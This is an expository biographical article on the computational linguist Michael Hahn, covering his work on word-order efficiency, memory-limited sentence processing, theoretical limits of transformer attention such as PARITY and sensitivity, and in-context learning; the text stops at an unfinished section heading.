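# Michael Hahn: from linguistics at Stanford to transformer theory at Saarland University

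## Training in Tübingen, Edinburgh and Stanford, and the study of word order

Michael Hahn is a computational linguist and a professor at Saarland University in Saarbrücken, Germany. Hahn is best known for proofs about what transformers, the neural networks behind today's language models, cannot compute or can hardly learn. The first appeared in 2020. In June 2026 the DFG, Germany's main public funder of research, awarded Hahn its Heinz Maier-Leibnitz Prize. According to the award speech, *Laudatio auf den Preisträger Professor Dr. Michael Hahn* (DFG, 2026), the limits of transformers still lead to errors that more data alone cannot fix. Knowing which errors come from the design lets developers stop trying to remove them through training.

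Hahn's work on transformers grew out of linguistics. Before moving to Saarbrücken, Hahn wrote mostly about human language, above all why languages order words as they do.

### Education and first papers

Hahn's online CV lists three degrees from the University of Tübingen between 2010 and 2015: a bachelor's in computational linguistics, then a bachelor's and a master's in mathematics. He wrote papers in both subjects. From 2011 to 2014 he presented work on the grammar of Arabic and of Khoekhoe, a language of southern Africa, at the yearly conference on Head-Driven Phrase Structure Grammar, a formalism that describes a grammar as a system of exact constraints. One of the Khoekhoe papers already dealt with variation in word order.

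Mathematics led Hahn to the theory of formal languages, which are sets of symbol strings defined by an exact rule. In 2015 he published a paper with Andreas Krebs, Klaus-Jörn Lange and Michael Ludwig on one family of such languages and its place inside NC1, a class of problems that very shallow circuits can solve. He published a paper on algebra with Krebs and Howard Straubing in 2018. His 2020 proof also concerned what a shallow device can compute, this time a transformer.

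Hahn spent 2015–2016 at the University of Edinburgh as a visiting student of Frank Keller, who works on computational models of reading, and then began a doctorate in linguistics at Stanford. Judith Degen and Dan Jurafsky co-advised the doctorate, and Michael C. Frank was the third committee member. In 2018 Hahn interned under Marco Baroni at Facebook AI Research in Paris, and in 2019 they published a paper on what a neural network learns about language from text with no spaces between the words. Hahn also visited Edward Gibson's group at MIT in 2019, which studies how people process sentences. Richard Futrell, a co-author on much of the work below, was at the University of California, Irvine, by 2020.

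Hahn's dissertation is titled *Computational and Communicative Efficiency in Language*. Sources differ by a year on its date. Hahn's CV lists the Stanford years as ending in 2022, but when Saarland University (2021) announced the appointment in September 2021, it gave 2021 as the year of the doctorate and October 2022 as the start in Saarbrücken.

### Prediction, surprisal and attention

A language model assigns a probability to every word that could come next in a text. Training adjusts the model's parameters to give high probabilities to the words that do come next. The surprisal of a word is the negative logarithm of its probability in its context. With logarithms to base 2, a word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of one bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a surprisal of ten bits. Psycholinguists use surprisal as a measure of processing effort because people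 take longer to read words with high surprisal.

The older networks for this task are recurrent. They read a text one symbol at a time and carry a running state forward, so anything they need later has to fit into that state. A transformer avoids this bottleneck through attention, which weighs the other positions in a text when the network computes its representation of one position. It does this in a fixed number of layers, however long the text is. Current models often write out intermediate steps before an answer, which is called chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the text that the model reads next, which gives it more rounds of computation than its layers alone would allow.

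Hahn's first work on attention was about eye movements in reading. Readers skip about 40% of the words in a text and seem to understand it no worse. Hahn and Keller (2016), in *Modeling Human Reading with Neural Attention*, proposed that people look at only as many words as they need, and built a recurrent network to test the idea. An attention module uses a preview of each word, the network's state and the probability the network had given that word to choose whether the network reads or skips it. For a skipped word, the network gets a blank. At the end it has to reproduce the whole text from memory, and during training it receives a fixed penalty for every word it read. This yes-or-no choice for each word is called "hard" attention, while the "soft" attention used in transformers spreads graded weights over all the words at once.

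Hahn and Keller trained the network on some 195,000 newspaper articles, without any eye-movement data, and then compared it with ten English readers. It correctly predicted whether a reader would look at a word or skip it in 63.7% of cases, against 52.6% for random guessing. A rule based only on word length did better, at 68.4%, so the network's accuracy is weak support for the theory. The order of the skips is stronger evidence. When people have just looked at one word, their chance of looking at the next falls to 0.85 times its usual value. The network showed the same pattern without being designed to, with a factor of 0.81, while a rule based on word frequency produced a weaker effect, 0.91.

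### Word order in 51 languages

The reading model treats behaviour as a compromise between accuracy and effort. At Stanford, Hahn applied the same kind of reasoning to whole languages.

In Arabic the verb comes before its object, and the word for "to" comes before its noun. In Japanese both orders are reversed. Languages of these two types are about equally common, while languages that mix them, with the verb first and "to" after the noun or the other way round, are rare. The linguist Joseph Greenberg described a whole group of such correlations in 1963. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2020), in *Universals of word order reflect optimization of grammars for efficient communication*, examined the eight that they could check in annotated text. English words stand in for the Arabic and Japanese here:

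| Elements | Verb before object (Arabic) | Object before verb (Japanese) |
|---|---|---|
| Adposition and noun | to + friend | friend + to |
| "Be" and its complement | was + a friend | a friend + was |
| Auxiliary and verb | will + write | write + will |
| Noun and possessor | friend + of John | John's + friend |
| Noun and relative clause | books + that you read | that you read + books |
| "That" and its clause | that + she arrives | she arrives + that |
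| Verb and adpositional phrase | went + to school | to school + went |
| "Want" and the second verb | want + to go | to go + want |

Their explanation goes back to George Zipf, who argued in 1949 that every language is shaped by speakers, who want few and simple forms, and listeners, who want a different form for every meaning. Hahn and colleagues quantified these two pressures as predictability and parseability. Predictability is the negative entropy of a language's sentences, so it is high when average surprisal is low. Parseability is the mutual information between sentences and their grammatical structures, or how much a listener learns about who did what to whom from the string of words. Efficiency is the weighted sum parseability + λ × predictability, with λ set at 0.9. Neither term is enough alone. For example, a language with only one sentence would be perfectly predictable but would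 tell the listener nothing.

To measure these quantities, they needed text in many languages with the grammatical relations marked. They used 700,000 sentences (11.7 million words) in 51 languages from the Universal Dependencies project. In this format, every word except the root of the sentence is attached to another word, its head, by one of 37 relations such as "subject" or "object". A word-order grammar is then a list of 37 numbers between −1 and 1, one for each relation. Words whose relation has a negative number go before the head, the others go after it, and the size of the number determines which words are closer to the head.

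This makes it possible to invent languages. For example, one can take the Japanese corpus, keep its sentence structures, and reorder the words using a random list of numbers. The resulting language has the same content as the corpus and consistent rules, but an invented word order. Hahn and colleagues made 50 such languages for each of the 51 real ones. They used a recurrent network to estimate how predictable each language was and a neural parser to estimate how well its structures could be recovered. To keep the comparison fair, they also reduced each real language to a list of 37 numbers.

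All 51 real grammars did better than their invented counterparts on at least one of the two measures, with 90% doing better on parseability and 80% on predictability.

The second half of the study is a harder test than showing that real languages beat random ones, which is perhaps not very surprising. The researchers used an optimisation procedure to search for the numbers that made each language most efficient, four times with the verb before the object and four times with the object first. The procedure made no reference to Greenberg's correlations, yet all eight held in most of the optimised grammars, and the estimated probability that efficiency predicts all eight was 0.99. Optimising for predictability alone or parseability alone did not produce the full set. The researchers had registered the analysis in advance, which matters in a study with so many modelling choices.

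The optimised grammars also kept related words close together, as real languages do, though the efficiency measure did not directly reward this. Linguists had usually attributed this pattern to limited memory, but the measure included no memory limit.

The design fixes the position of the object and is used to study what goes with it, so it cannot explain why a language puts the object first or last. Hahn and Xu (2022) studied that question with data from 80 languages in *Crosslinguistic word order variation reflects evolutionary pressures of dependency and information locality*.

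### Objections to the efficiency account

The method depends on the invented languages being a sensible baseline. *Liberating language research from dogmas of the 20th century* (2015), a commentary on an earlier study by Futrell and others, objected that the random orders in that study were not really random because they ruled out crossing dependencies, where lines drawn between related words would cross. That ban may be a product of the pressure under study. Hahn's grammars also rule out crossing, since they place each phrase as a block. But a baseline that already contains part of the benefit makes real languages look less special than they are, so the objection is more a problem for the theory's tidiness than for the result.

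The grammars are also too rigid. *A Cross-Linguistic Pressure for Uniform Information Density in Word Order* (2023), a later study led by Thomas Hikaru Clark and co-authored by Hahn, used the same grammars and states that real word orders are not consistent in the way they assume. German, for example, puts the verb in different places in main and subordinate clauses, which a grammar consisting of 37 numbers cannot express.

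The choice of languages also matters, because related languages inherit word orders, and a pattern that looks universal may come from shared ancestry. *Word length predicts word order* (2025) criticizes the 80-language sample because most of it is Indo-European. The 51-language sample from 2020 has a similar problem, since most of the world's languages have no annotated corpus. According to *Phylogenetic Typology*, Dunn and colleagues tested eight word-order features in four language families, found almost no agreement between the families, and concluded that word order changes by different rules in each one.

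The best current evidence supports a position between Greenberg's and Dunn's. Verkerk, who works in the same Saarbrücken department as Hahn, Shcherbakova and colleagues (2025) tested 191 proposed universals on a much larger database in *Enduring constraints on grammar revealed by Bayesian spatiophylogenetic analyses*. Without any correction for ancestry and geography, 174 of the 191 seemed to hold. After that correction and a further test of how the features changed over time, 60 survived. Of the 65 universals that link one word order to another, the kind Hahn studied, 24 survived. A theory of efficiency therefore still has patterns to explain, though fewer than the raw count suggests. Hahn and colleagues took their eight correlations from an earlier survey and treated them as established. If stricter tests ruled out some of them, a theory that predicts all eight would predict too many.

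Even a well-supported universal may have a cause other than efficiency. Prepositions often start out as verbs. A verb meaning "give" can develop into a word meaning "for", and if verbs precede objects in that language, the new word will precede its noun. Verkerk and colleagues describe this route and say that their data cannot decide between such explanations. This seems the most serious difficulty for the 2020 study, because historical change alone would then produce the first correlation in the table, whether or not it benefited speakers. Hahn and colleagues showed that the common orders are efficient, but they left open how languages come to be that way, and the orders could have arisen for some other reason.

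In *Cross-Linguistic Trade-Offs and Causal Relationships Between Cues to Grammatical Subject and Object*, Levshina (2021) makes the related point that the features used in this kind of research, such as "has case marking", summarize a language and do not directly record how speakers use a cue in context. Hahn's measures partly avoid this problem because they are computed over actual sentences, but they still score a whole grammar. In a handbook chapter, Levshina (2026) nevertheless defends efficiency as an explanation of both universals and the quirks of individual languages, and proposes mechanisms by which speakers could produce it without intending to.

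### The cost of remembering

The 2020 measure assumed a listener who forgets nothing. Hahn, Degen and Futrell (2021), in *Modeling Word and Morpheme Order in Natural Language as an Efficient Trade-Off*, dropped that assumption. A listener who stores more about the preceding words can predict the next one better, so surprisal falls as memory increases. How much it falls for a given increase in memory depends on the language.

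The central quantity is I_t, the information that a word gives about the word t places later, over and above what the words in between already give. To use it, the listener has to carry I_t bits for t steps. Since this happens at every word, t packets of that size are in memory at any moment, and the bill comes to t × I_t. From this the authors proved a bound. Suppose a listener's memory holds no more than

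I₁ + 2·I₂ + 3·I₃ + … + T·I_T bits.

Then average surprisal is at least

S∞ + I_(T+1) + I_(T+2) + …,

where S∞ is the surprisal that would remain with perfect memory. The bound holds for any memory of limited capacity, whatever its inner workings. Languages come off best when the words that predict each other stand close together, a property that the authors call information locality.

An artificial language from an earlier experiment shows the size of the effect. Learners encountered two word orders equally often but came to prefer the one with shorter dependencies. The accepted manuscript of *Tradeoff of Memory and Surprisal* calculates that both orders are equally predictable overall, but that about 0.105 bits of useful information is two words back in the preferred order and five words back in the other. Retaining that information takes roughly 0.2 bits of memory in the preferred order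 and 0.5 in the other.

They then compared 54 real languages with invented versions of them, and 50 had a better trade-off than the typical invented version. The exceptions were Latvian, North Sami, Polish and Slovak, which all have rather free word order. Free order may serve another purpose, such as marking what the listener already knows. They could test this only in Czech, where the advantage of the real order grew once the invented grammars also marked such information. The two papers offer different explanations for why related words stand together, only one of which depends on limited memory.

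The same reasoning should apply inside words, to morphemes, the smallest parts that carry meaning. Optimising the trade-off put 95% of pairs of Japanese verb suffixes in the right order, but only 76% in Sesotho, a Bantu language. Hahn, Mathew and Degen (2022), in *Morpheme Ordering Across Languages Reflects Optimization for Processing Efficiency*, added Korean, Turkish, Hungarian and Finnish. For nouns, every optimised order placed the plural ending closer to the stem than the case ending, which is another of Greenberg's universals. How likely a plural is depends on the noun (shoes come in pairs, hats do not), whereas almost any noun can take any case. For verbs, the method reached at least 90% accuracy everywhere except on Sesotho suffixes, but it placed the Finnish passive marker too far from the stem. Hahn and his co-authors reply, fairly but after the fact, that the Finnish passive behaves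 unlike most passives and that rival theories based on meaning would make the same mistake.

### Nested clauses

Memory limits show most plainly when one clause sits inside another. "The report that the doctor who the diplomat mistrusted cured the patient was surprising" is grammatical, but most readers get lost in it and have trouble at "was". Psycholinguists had two main kinds of theory for this, one in which people struggle with words they did not expect and another in which they struggle with words that force them to retrieve something from much earlier in the sentence. The first kind does not explain the difficulty at "was" well, because a reader who remembered the whole sentence up to that point would expect such a verb.

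Hahn, Futrell, Roger Levy and Edward Gibson combined the two ideas in *A resource-rational model of human processing of recursive linguistic structure* (2022). In their model, each past word survives in memory with a probability that depends on the word and on how long ago it came. The reader fills the gaps with whatever was most likely there, then predicts the next word from the repaired version. The researchers used GPT-2, a transformer language model from 2019, to estimate what is likely in English. They optimized the survival probabilities to keep average surprisal as low as possible while the model retained a fixed number of words, ten of the last twenty in the main results. The model learned to keep recent words and rare words, much as people do.

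A reader with such a memory might well misremember "the report that the doctor…" as "the report by the doctor…" and so expect one verb fewer. This leads to a prediction that neither older theory makes. "Fact" is followed by "that" about 70% of the time, and "report" only about 0.7% of the time. A reader who began with "the fact" should therefore be more likely to remember that a clause was open, and should read the last verb faster.

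The researchers tested this on 100 English speakers, who read sentences by choosing each next word from a pair. In the nested sentences, people were 166 milliseconds faster at the last verb after "fact" than after "report". In simple sentences without a "that" clause, they were 297 milliseconds slower after "fact", since it had led them to expect such a clause. The researchers found both effects again in a second experiment with 200 people. There, people also took longer at the last verb when the verb before it could have gone with the first noun, as "annoyed the patient" can go with "report" but "cured the patient" cannot. In a third experiment, people completed unfinished sentences in English, Spanish or German, and speakers of all three languages left out a verb more often after nouns like "report".

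The result depends on how many words the model can remember. If it keeps about 17 or more, it behaves like a reader with perfect memory, and the nested sentences give it no special trouble. If it keeps four or fewer, the differences between nouns disappear. The number of words is a free parameter, and Hahn and colleagues used one value for all readers instead of fitting it to each one. They also ran GPT-2 alone with the full context, but it did not reproduce the human pattern, so the forgetting had to be added to the model.

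## The proof that attention has limits, and the idea of sensitivity

Hahn's first proof about transformers also concerned nested structure. Hahn wrote the paper, *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, alone as a linguistics student, posted it in June 2019 and published it in 2020. Transformers were then replacing recurrent networks in language software. Several researchers suspected that a network that handles all positions in parallel must be weaker in some ways than one that reads in order, but no one had proved it. Hahn (2019) proved it for two formal languages.

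### Negation and brackets

PARITY is the set of strings of 0s and 1s that contain an even number of 1s. The string 0110 belongs to it, but 0111 does not. A machine with two states can recognise it by starting in the state "even" and switching at every 1. Interpreting a sentence with repeated negations involves the same problem. "It is not the case that it is not the case that it is raining" is true exactly when it is raining, and one more "not" reverses that. A system that cannot compute PARITY therefore cannot reliably evaluate logical formulas.

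The other language, 2DYCK, contains the correctly closed strings of round and square brackets, such as ([]) but not ([)]. Nested clauses have the same structure. In "the doctor who the diplomat mistrusted cured the patient", "the doctor" and its verb "cured" are like an opening and a closing bracket, with a complete clause between them. Noam Chomsky and Marcel-Paul Schützenberger showed in 1963 that every context-free language, the kind of formal language linguists use to describe phrase structure, can be derived from a bracket language through two simple operations. Brackets are therefore a fair test of whether a device can handle hierarchy at all.

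### Hard attention

Each transformer layer contains several attention heads, which independently weigh the other positions. Under hard attention, a head attends only to the position with the highest score. Real transformers use soft attention, but hard attention is a plausible simplification because many trained heads put most of their weight on one or a few positions.

Hahn proved that, for any hard-attention transformer and any small share of its input, say 10%, that share of the symbols can be set so that the output depends on at most c of the remaining ones. This holds for all long enough inputs, and c does not grow with the length of the input.

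The proof removes the layers one at a time. For a given head, Hahn ranks the positions by the highest score that each could reach, then fixes the symbols at one of the top positions so that it reaches that score. The head can then select only that position or one ranked above it. But every position has its own heads, and fixing symbols separately for each head would use up the whole input. Hahn instead fixes symbols at random and shows that the probability of dealing with all the heads at once is greater than zero, so at least one suitable choice exists. Every value in the first layer then depends on a bounded number of symbols, so one can treat that layer as part of the input and repeat the argument for the next.

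This means the transformer cannot compute PARITY, because a long string will contain free symbols that don't affect the output, although flipping any one of them changes the correct answer. For brackets, Hahn began by setting the first fifth of the string to "(" and the last fifth to ")". The middle can still make the string correct or incorrect, but the transformer's output depends on only a few of the symbols there.

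In 1984 Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser had used the same idea of fixing inputs to show that shallow circuits of limited size cannot compute PARITY. The older proofs did not seem to apply to networks that compute with real numbers, and the layer-by-layer argument was new.

The proof does not apply to some simple languages. For example, a hard-attention transformer can recognise strings made up only of 1s, because a head can search for a 0 and a single 0 is enough to reject the string. The proof works only when no small set of symbols can decide the answer. Hahn connected this to sensitivity, the number of single changes to an input that would change the correct output, and announced plans to study it further.

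### Soft attention

In soft attention, the weights on all n positions of the input add up to 1. Because the parameters are fixed, the scores stay within a fixed range, so no position can receive more weight than some constant divided by n. Changing one symbol may greatly change the representation at its own position, but it affects every other position only through a weight of order 1/n. The same happens in the next layer. With a fixed number of layers, the output at the final position therefore changes by at most a constant divided by n.

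Two strings that differ in one bit have opposite parities, but a transformer's outputs for them become almost the same as the strings get longer, so the probability it assigns to the right answer falls towards chance. A recurrent network does not have this problem, because it can flip its state at every 1 however long the string is.

This second result is weaker than the one for hard attention because it limits how confident a transformer can be, without settling whether it can always be right. A transformer that always gave the right answer a probability of 50.001% would still be right every time. Hahn explained that ruling out perfect accuracy on logical formulas would have settled a long-standing open problem in complexity theory.

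Both results are asymptotic. For any maximum length, someone can build a transformer that handles every string up to that length, though a longer maximum may require a larger network. Hahn wrote that the results "need not constitute conclusive evidence for practical limitations" of language software.

Hahn suggested that transformers may do well with language despite these limits because people find nesting so hard to process that they use it only in restricted ways. In some psycholinguistic models, a reader retrieves chunks stored earlier at each new word, much as attention does, and these models cannot count brackets either. Hahn returned to nested sentences in the 2022 model of forgetful readers.

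### A transformer that computes PARITY

The main objection came from Chiang and Cholak (2022) at the University of Notre Dame. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, they built a two-layer soft-attention transformer that recognises PARITY with perfect accuracy at any length. In the first layer, a head spreads its attention evenly, which gives the share of 1s in the string. If there are k of them, the network uses this share to mark position k. In the second layer, one head gives more weight to odd positions and another to even ones, and the difference between them shows whether k is odd or even. The network receives each position as a fraction of the total length. *A completely uniform transformer for parity* (2025) removes that dependence on length but needs a third layer.

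The two-layer network is always right but, as Hahn's bound requires, becomes less confident as strings get longer. Chiang and Cholak solved this with layer normalization, a standard component that rescales each vector to a fixed variance and can therefore turn a tiny difference between two outputs into a large one. Hahn's proof assumes that a small change in any component's input causes a proportionally small change in its output, which isn't true of layer normalization in its original form. In practice, programmers add a small constant to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. The bound then applies again, and in Chiang and Cholak's tests confidence again declined with length.

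They tried many settings but never managed to train a transformer to do the same thing. When they varied just one parameter of their own solution, the error rose and fell so rapidly that gradient descent, the step-by-step search that trains neural networks, would have had little chance of finding the right value.

The shrinking influence of single symbols turned out to matter in training. Transformers that learned to report the first bit of short strings made mistakes on strings of length 1,000, because the attention on the first position became too diluted. Chiang and Cholak fixed this by multiplying the attention scores by the logarithm of the length. The same change improved machine translation when they trained on short sentences and tested on long ones.

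The objection doesn't affect the hard-attention theorem, and the soft-attention theorem remains true under its assumptions. But the objection undermines the obvious explanation for why transformers struggle with PARITY, because if a transformer that can do the task exists, the difficulty must be in finding it.

### Sensitivity in 15 language tasks

By then Hahn had studied sensitivity as planned, at first with real language instead of strings of bits. In *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021), Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell proposed that a task is hard for simple models when many separate parts of the input could each change the answer.

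Such parts are harder to count in a sentence than in a string of bits, because most random word changes produce nonsense, and sometimes only changing a whole phrase will alter the meaning. The researchers therefore used the language model XLNet to generate plausible replacements for a part of the sentence, and another model, RoBERTa, to label the results. They scored each part by how much the label varied, from 0 if the replacements never changed it to 1 if they split evenly between two opposite labels. The block sensitivity of the sentence is the highest total score from any way of dividing it into parts that do not overlap.

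For example, in the film review "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", XLNet replaced "seductive" with words like "charming" and "stylish", and the review stayed positive. In "a painfully funny ode to bad behavior", it replaced "funny" with "beautiful" but also with "bleak". The first review has a block sensitivity of 0.93, and the second has 1.88.

Of the 15 tasks, those that involved sorting reviews and opinions had low sensitivity. Textual entailment, where the system has to decide whether one passage implies another, had some of the highest. The researchers then compared sensitivity with how much different models improved on always guessing the most common answer. The correlation was −0.71 for a model that only averages word representations and −0.82 for a recurrent network without pretraining, so both tended to do worse on more sensitive tasks. For RoBERTa, a large pretrained transformer,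 the correlation was close to zero, at −0.05.

Since RoBERTa also supplied the labels, the high scores might have reflected its erratic behaviour on odd sentences. To check this, Hahn and colleagues asked people to label the altered versions of 60 film reviews and 30 entailment items. Sensitivity computed from human labels correlated with the automatic estimates at 0.85 for reviews and 0.91 for entailment. In another experiment, 30 people rewrote inputs to reverse the answer and earned a bonus for each additional separate place where they could do so. They found more such places in the entailment items than in the reviews, and more in inputs with higher estimated sensitivity. Input length made no difference. These checks cover only two of the tasks, but they make it unlikely that the contrast between easy and hard tasks is an artefact of the model.

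RoBERTa's success is consistent with the 2019 bound because the sensitivity of ordinary text is modest. By the models' estimate, one entailment example had five sensitive parts, whereas the sensitivity of PARITY grows with every added bit. Hahn and colleagues conjectured that pretraining teaches a network generally useful operations of high sensitivity, so it has only a simple decision to learn for each new task.

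### Sharp minima

In Saarbrücken, Hahn and Mark Rofin returned to the question that Chiang and Cholak had left open. Existing theory erred in both directions. Results on what transformers can express made PARITY look easy, though transformers hardly learn it, while the O(1/n) bound made it look hard to report the first bit of a string, which they learn well. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explained the difference through average sensitivity. For each string, count the single bits whose flipping changes the correct answer, then average over all strings of that length. With three bits, the counts are:

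| String | PARITY | Majority | First bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 001, 010, 100 | 3 each | 2 each | 1 each |
| 011, 101, 110 | 3 each | 2 each | 1 each |
| 111 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 3 | 1.5 | 1 |

The gap widens as strings get longer. For strings of 101 bits, the average sensitivity is 101 for PARITY, about 8 for majority and still 1 for the first bit.

Because attention dilutes each symbol's influence, a transformer can be very sensitive on long inputs only if something amplifies small differences. Large parameters can do this, and so can layer normalization, which divides a vector by its standard deviation. Layer normalization amplifies strongly only when that standard deviation is close to zero, which means the values in the vector are almost equal. A small random change to the parameters will usually make the values less equal. The amplification then drops sharply,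 and the network computes a much less sensitive function.

Hahn and Rofin turned this into a theorem about sharpness. Change all the parameters by a small random step of size ρ, and take the average squared change in the output over all inputs of length n. When the outputs are −1 or 1, this quantity is, for very long inputs and however small the step, at least about

average sensitivity / n − L · exp(−Ω(d)).

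Here L is the number of layers and d the number of dimensions in each representation. The second term shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. For PARITY, the first term is 1, the same error the network would make by always answering 0, halfway between yes and no. For majority and the first bit, the first term goes to zero and the theorem imposes no limit.

Researchers picture a model's error as a landscape over all possible parameter settings, with good solutions at the low points. A transformer that computes PARITY on long strings sits in a very narrow hole, surrounded by settings that fail. Any such transformer must therefore have the fragility that Chiang and Cholak had seen in one parameter of their own network. This also explains why a solution for short strings tends to break on longer ones, since even a slight deviation from the exact solution causes failure as the input grows.

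The theorem requires the number of dimensions, d, to be more than 12 times the number of layers, L. This condition is mild. The language model LLaMA 7B, for example, has 32 layers, so it would need more than 384 dimensions, and it has 4,096. The parameters may change with the length of the input, but their combined size must stay bounded.

Hahn and Rofin tested the prediction by training transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY, but it was orders of magnitude lower and barely rose for three other functions: majority, the first bit and the mean of the bits. The comparison includes only runs that learned the function. In training on 25-bit PARITY, sharpness jumped at the moment the error dropped to zero.

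They also trained networks on part of a random function over ten bits and used them to fill in the rest. The completed functions were less sensitive than the originals, and new networks trained on the completed functions reached flatter minima.

Chain of thought removes the difficulty. If a transformer writes down the running parity after each bit, each step depends only on the last result and the next bit, so its sensitivity stays constant. With this scratchpad, sharpness remained low even at lengths around 300.

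The paper lists four limitations. The theorem concerns the limit of very long inputs and gives no precise threshold for finite ones. It covers only functions with a single output. It applies to encoders, where every position can attend to every other, whereas today's chatbots mostly use decoders, where positions attend only to earlier ones. Finally, it describes the loss landscape but does not prove how gradient descent moves through it. The last limitation seems the most important, because the inference that training will not find a sharp solution rests on experiments and on a general tendency of training towards flat minima.

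The paper won a best paper award at ACL 2024, the yearly meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, in Bangkok. The association's online record for Hahn and Rofin lists both that award and one for machine learning, and Saarland University's *ACL 2024 Awards for LST Contributions!* (2024) confirms the best paper award.

### The share of parameter space

In *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi et al., 2026), Hahn and four researchers at ETH Zürich replaced average sensitivity with a more detailed measure. They counted the strings with zero sensitivity, those for which no single flip changes the answer. Majority has a great many, since most long strings are not close to a tie. PARITY and the first-bit function have none, even though the first-bit function has low average sensitivity.

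They proved that a transformer with randomly chosen parameters will, with probability 1, have at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) zero-sensitivity strings at every sufficiently large length N, where D is the number of dimensions. A Boolean function chosen at random has at least one such string only about 63% of the time, so the result does not merely reflect how common insensitive functions are.

The theorem assumes layer normalization without the small constant that practical software adds. With the constant, the limit is even stricter, because on long enough strings no transformer of fixed size can keep a fixed margin of confidence on any function except one that gives every string the same answer.

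For a network with the dimensions of LLaMA 7B, "long enough" must mean more than 500 bits, because the formula gives roughly N to the power of 59, which at N = 500 is more than the number of 500-bit strings. In experiments with 100-bit strings, Kövér and colleagues found that trained transformers reliably learned the first-bit function, although their theorem excludes it for long enough strings. The transformers also learned Majority, which Kövér and colleagues conjecture occupies a positive volume. Training again failed on PARITY.

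If training drew random parameters until some fitted the data, a solution with zero volume would have zero probability of being learned. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) uses an idealised learner of this kind to study length generalization, but gradient descent does not draw parameters at random. Kövér and colleagues cite work that links a solution's volume to how well trained networks generalize, but their proof covers networks before training.

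## Research in Saarbrücken with Navin Goyal and Xinting Huang

In October 2022, Hahn became a tenure-track professor of natural language processing in Saarland University's Department of Language Science and Technology. In its announcement, the university praised Hahn's work on how neural models represent and learn linguistic structure, on memory in human language comprehension, and on using information theory to explain the differences between languages instead of only describing them, but it did not mention transformers.

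In Saarbrücken, Hahn directs the Language, Computation, and Cognition Lab (LaCoCo). By June 2025, the emphasis had shifted to what the architectures behind language models can express, learn and reason about. Neuroexplicit, a research training group that Hahn was joining, described this as a major focus of the research in its notice *Welcome, Michael Hahn!* (2025), which also listed an affiliation with the computer science department.

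### In-context learning as repetition

A good language model continues the prompt "France Paris, Japan Tokyo, Kenya" with "Nairobi". It picks up the task from the examples, without any change to its parameters. Researchers call this ability in-context learning. Models are trained only to predict the next word of ordinary text, so it is not obvious why the ability appears.

In *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction* (2023), Hahn and Navin Goyal of Microsoft Research India tried to explain in-context learning by the structure of text. In their model, a grammar produces each document by combining operations such as "name the capital of x" or "do the following for several x". The operations form a tree, whose description length is its number of nodes. Larger trees are less likely, but only to a limited degree, since a tree with D nodes has a probability of at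 least exp(−ρD), where ρ is a constant of the grammar.

A predictor that knows this grammar can explain the prompt in two ways. The words may have come together by chance, which would be an enormous coincidence, or the document may repeat one operation for different countries. The second explanation needs only a description of "capital of", with length D, and some way of expressing n repetitions, whose cost Hahn and Goyal call R_n. The predictor therefore gives the correct answers a total surprisal of at most a constant times R_n + D. It can only make a mistake when the correct answer has a probability of one half or less, so each mistake uses up at least one bit of that total. Averaged over the choice of countries, this gives

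total errors on prompts with up to n examples = O(R_n + D).

If the grammar can express "for each" with a single extra node, R_n stays at 1 however many examples there are, and the predictor soon stops making mistakes. A more complicated task has a larger D and may need more examples.

The idea that language has a compact way to express repetition comes from linguistics. In "Paris is the capital of France, Rome of Italy and Madrid of Spain", the second and third parts leave out "is the capital" but express the same relation for new pairs. Linguists call this gapping. A context-free grammar expands each phrase independently of the others, so it has no general way to repeat an arbitrary operation, and R_n is infinite for more than one example. Many linguists think that natural language needs slightly more powerful grammars for other reasons, and R_n can be small in those grammars.

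The theory also explains why chain of thought helps. Suppose the task is to name the currency of a city's country. If the examples give the answer directly ("Kyoto yen"), the predictor has to identify the combined operation, and the bound depends on the length of its whole description. If the examples include the country ("Kyoto Japan yen"), the predictor can identify "country of" and "currency of" separately, and the bound for each step depends only on the length of that operation's description. Putting the country after the currency doesn't help, because the predictor must solve the whole task before it reaches the country.

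To test this on real transformers, Hahn and Goyal built artificial worlds. In the main setup, each world had 30 objects and ten random functions that map objects to objects. They generated 500 million tokens of text about each world in four ways, and trained models with 14 to 85 million parameters to predict the next token. The table shows the results for the largest model with 14 examples in the prompt. The hidden Markov model in two of the rows is a process that moves randomly between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step.

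| Training text | Content of a document | What the model learned in context |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made prompts | One function applied to every object | To apply a single function, and nothing else |
| Five hidden Markov models | Output from a mixture of five fixed processes | None of the tasks |
| A new hidden Markov model for each document | Output from a process used only once | Above chance on logical combinations of functions, but not on two-way classification or on applying one function after another |
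| Random small programs | Output from loops, variables and conditions | Near-perfect on simple tasks, above chance in every group |

Training on ready-made prompts thus taught the general skill poorly, while training on varied text with recombined operations worked much better. In-context learning disappeared when Hahn and Goyal removed loops or variables from the programs, but removing conditions made no noticeable difference.

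The models remained weak on two-way classification and on tasks with long logical definitions. They also did poorly when they had to apply two functions in a row without writing down the intermediate result. Even the largest model failed if the two functions had never appeared in the same training program, but the smallest model succeeded when the intermediate result came before the answer.

An earlier theory by Xie and colleagues (2022) treated the training text as a mixture of a few hidden Markov models, for example one for biographies and one for news. In this theory, a model that reads "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, Marie Curie was" recognises which source the prompt resembles. This works for a fixed set of tasks, but people ask language models to do things that no single source contains. Hahn and Goyal's grammar can combine existing parts into new tasks. They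 also point out that Xie and colleagues assumed repetition without saying so, because their model places texts about different people one after another. Hahn and Goyal assume repetition too, but they state the assumption openly and measure its effect.

The theorem is about an ideal predictor with unlimited data, so it shows that the ability can be learned from such text, not that a transformer will learn it. The hidden constants depend on the grammar, and for a small world the bound may exceed the number of examples that fit in a prompt. The artificial programs also repeat structure mostly within a document, whereas real texts share a vocabulary and grammar with one another. The experiments make the explanation plausible for language models but don't show that it is the main one.

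### Which tasks extend to longer inputs

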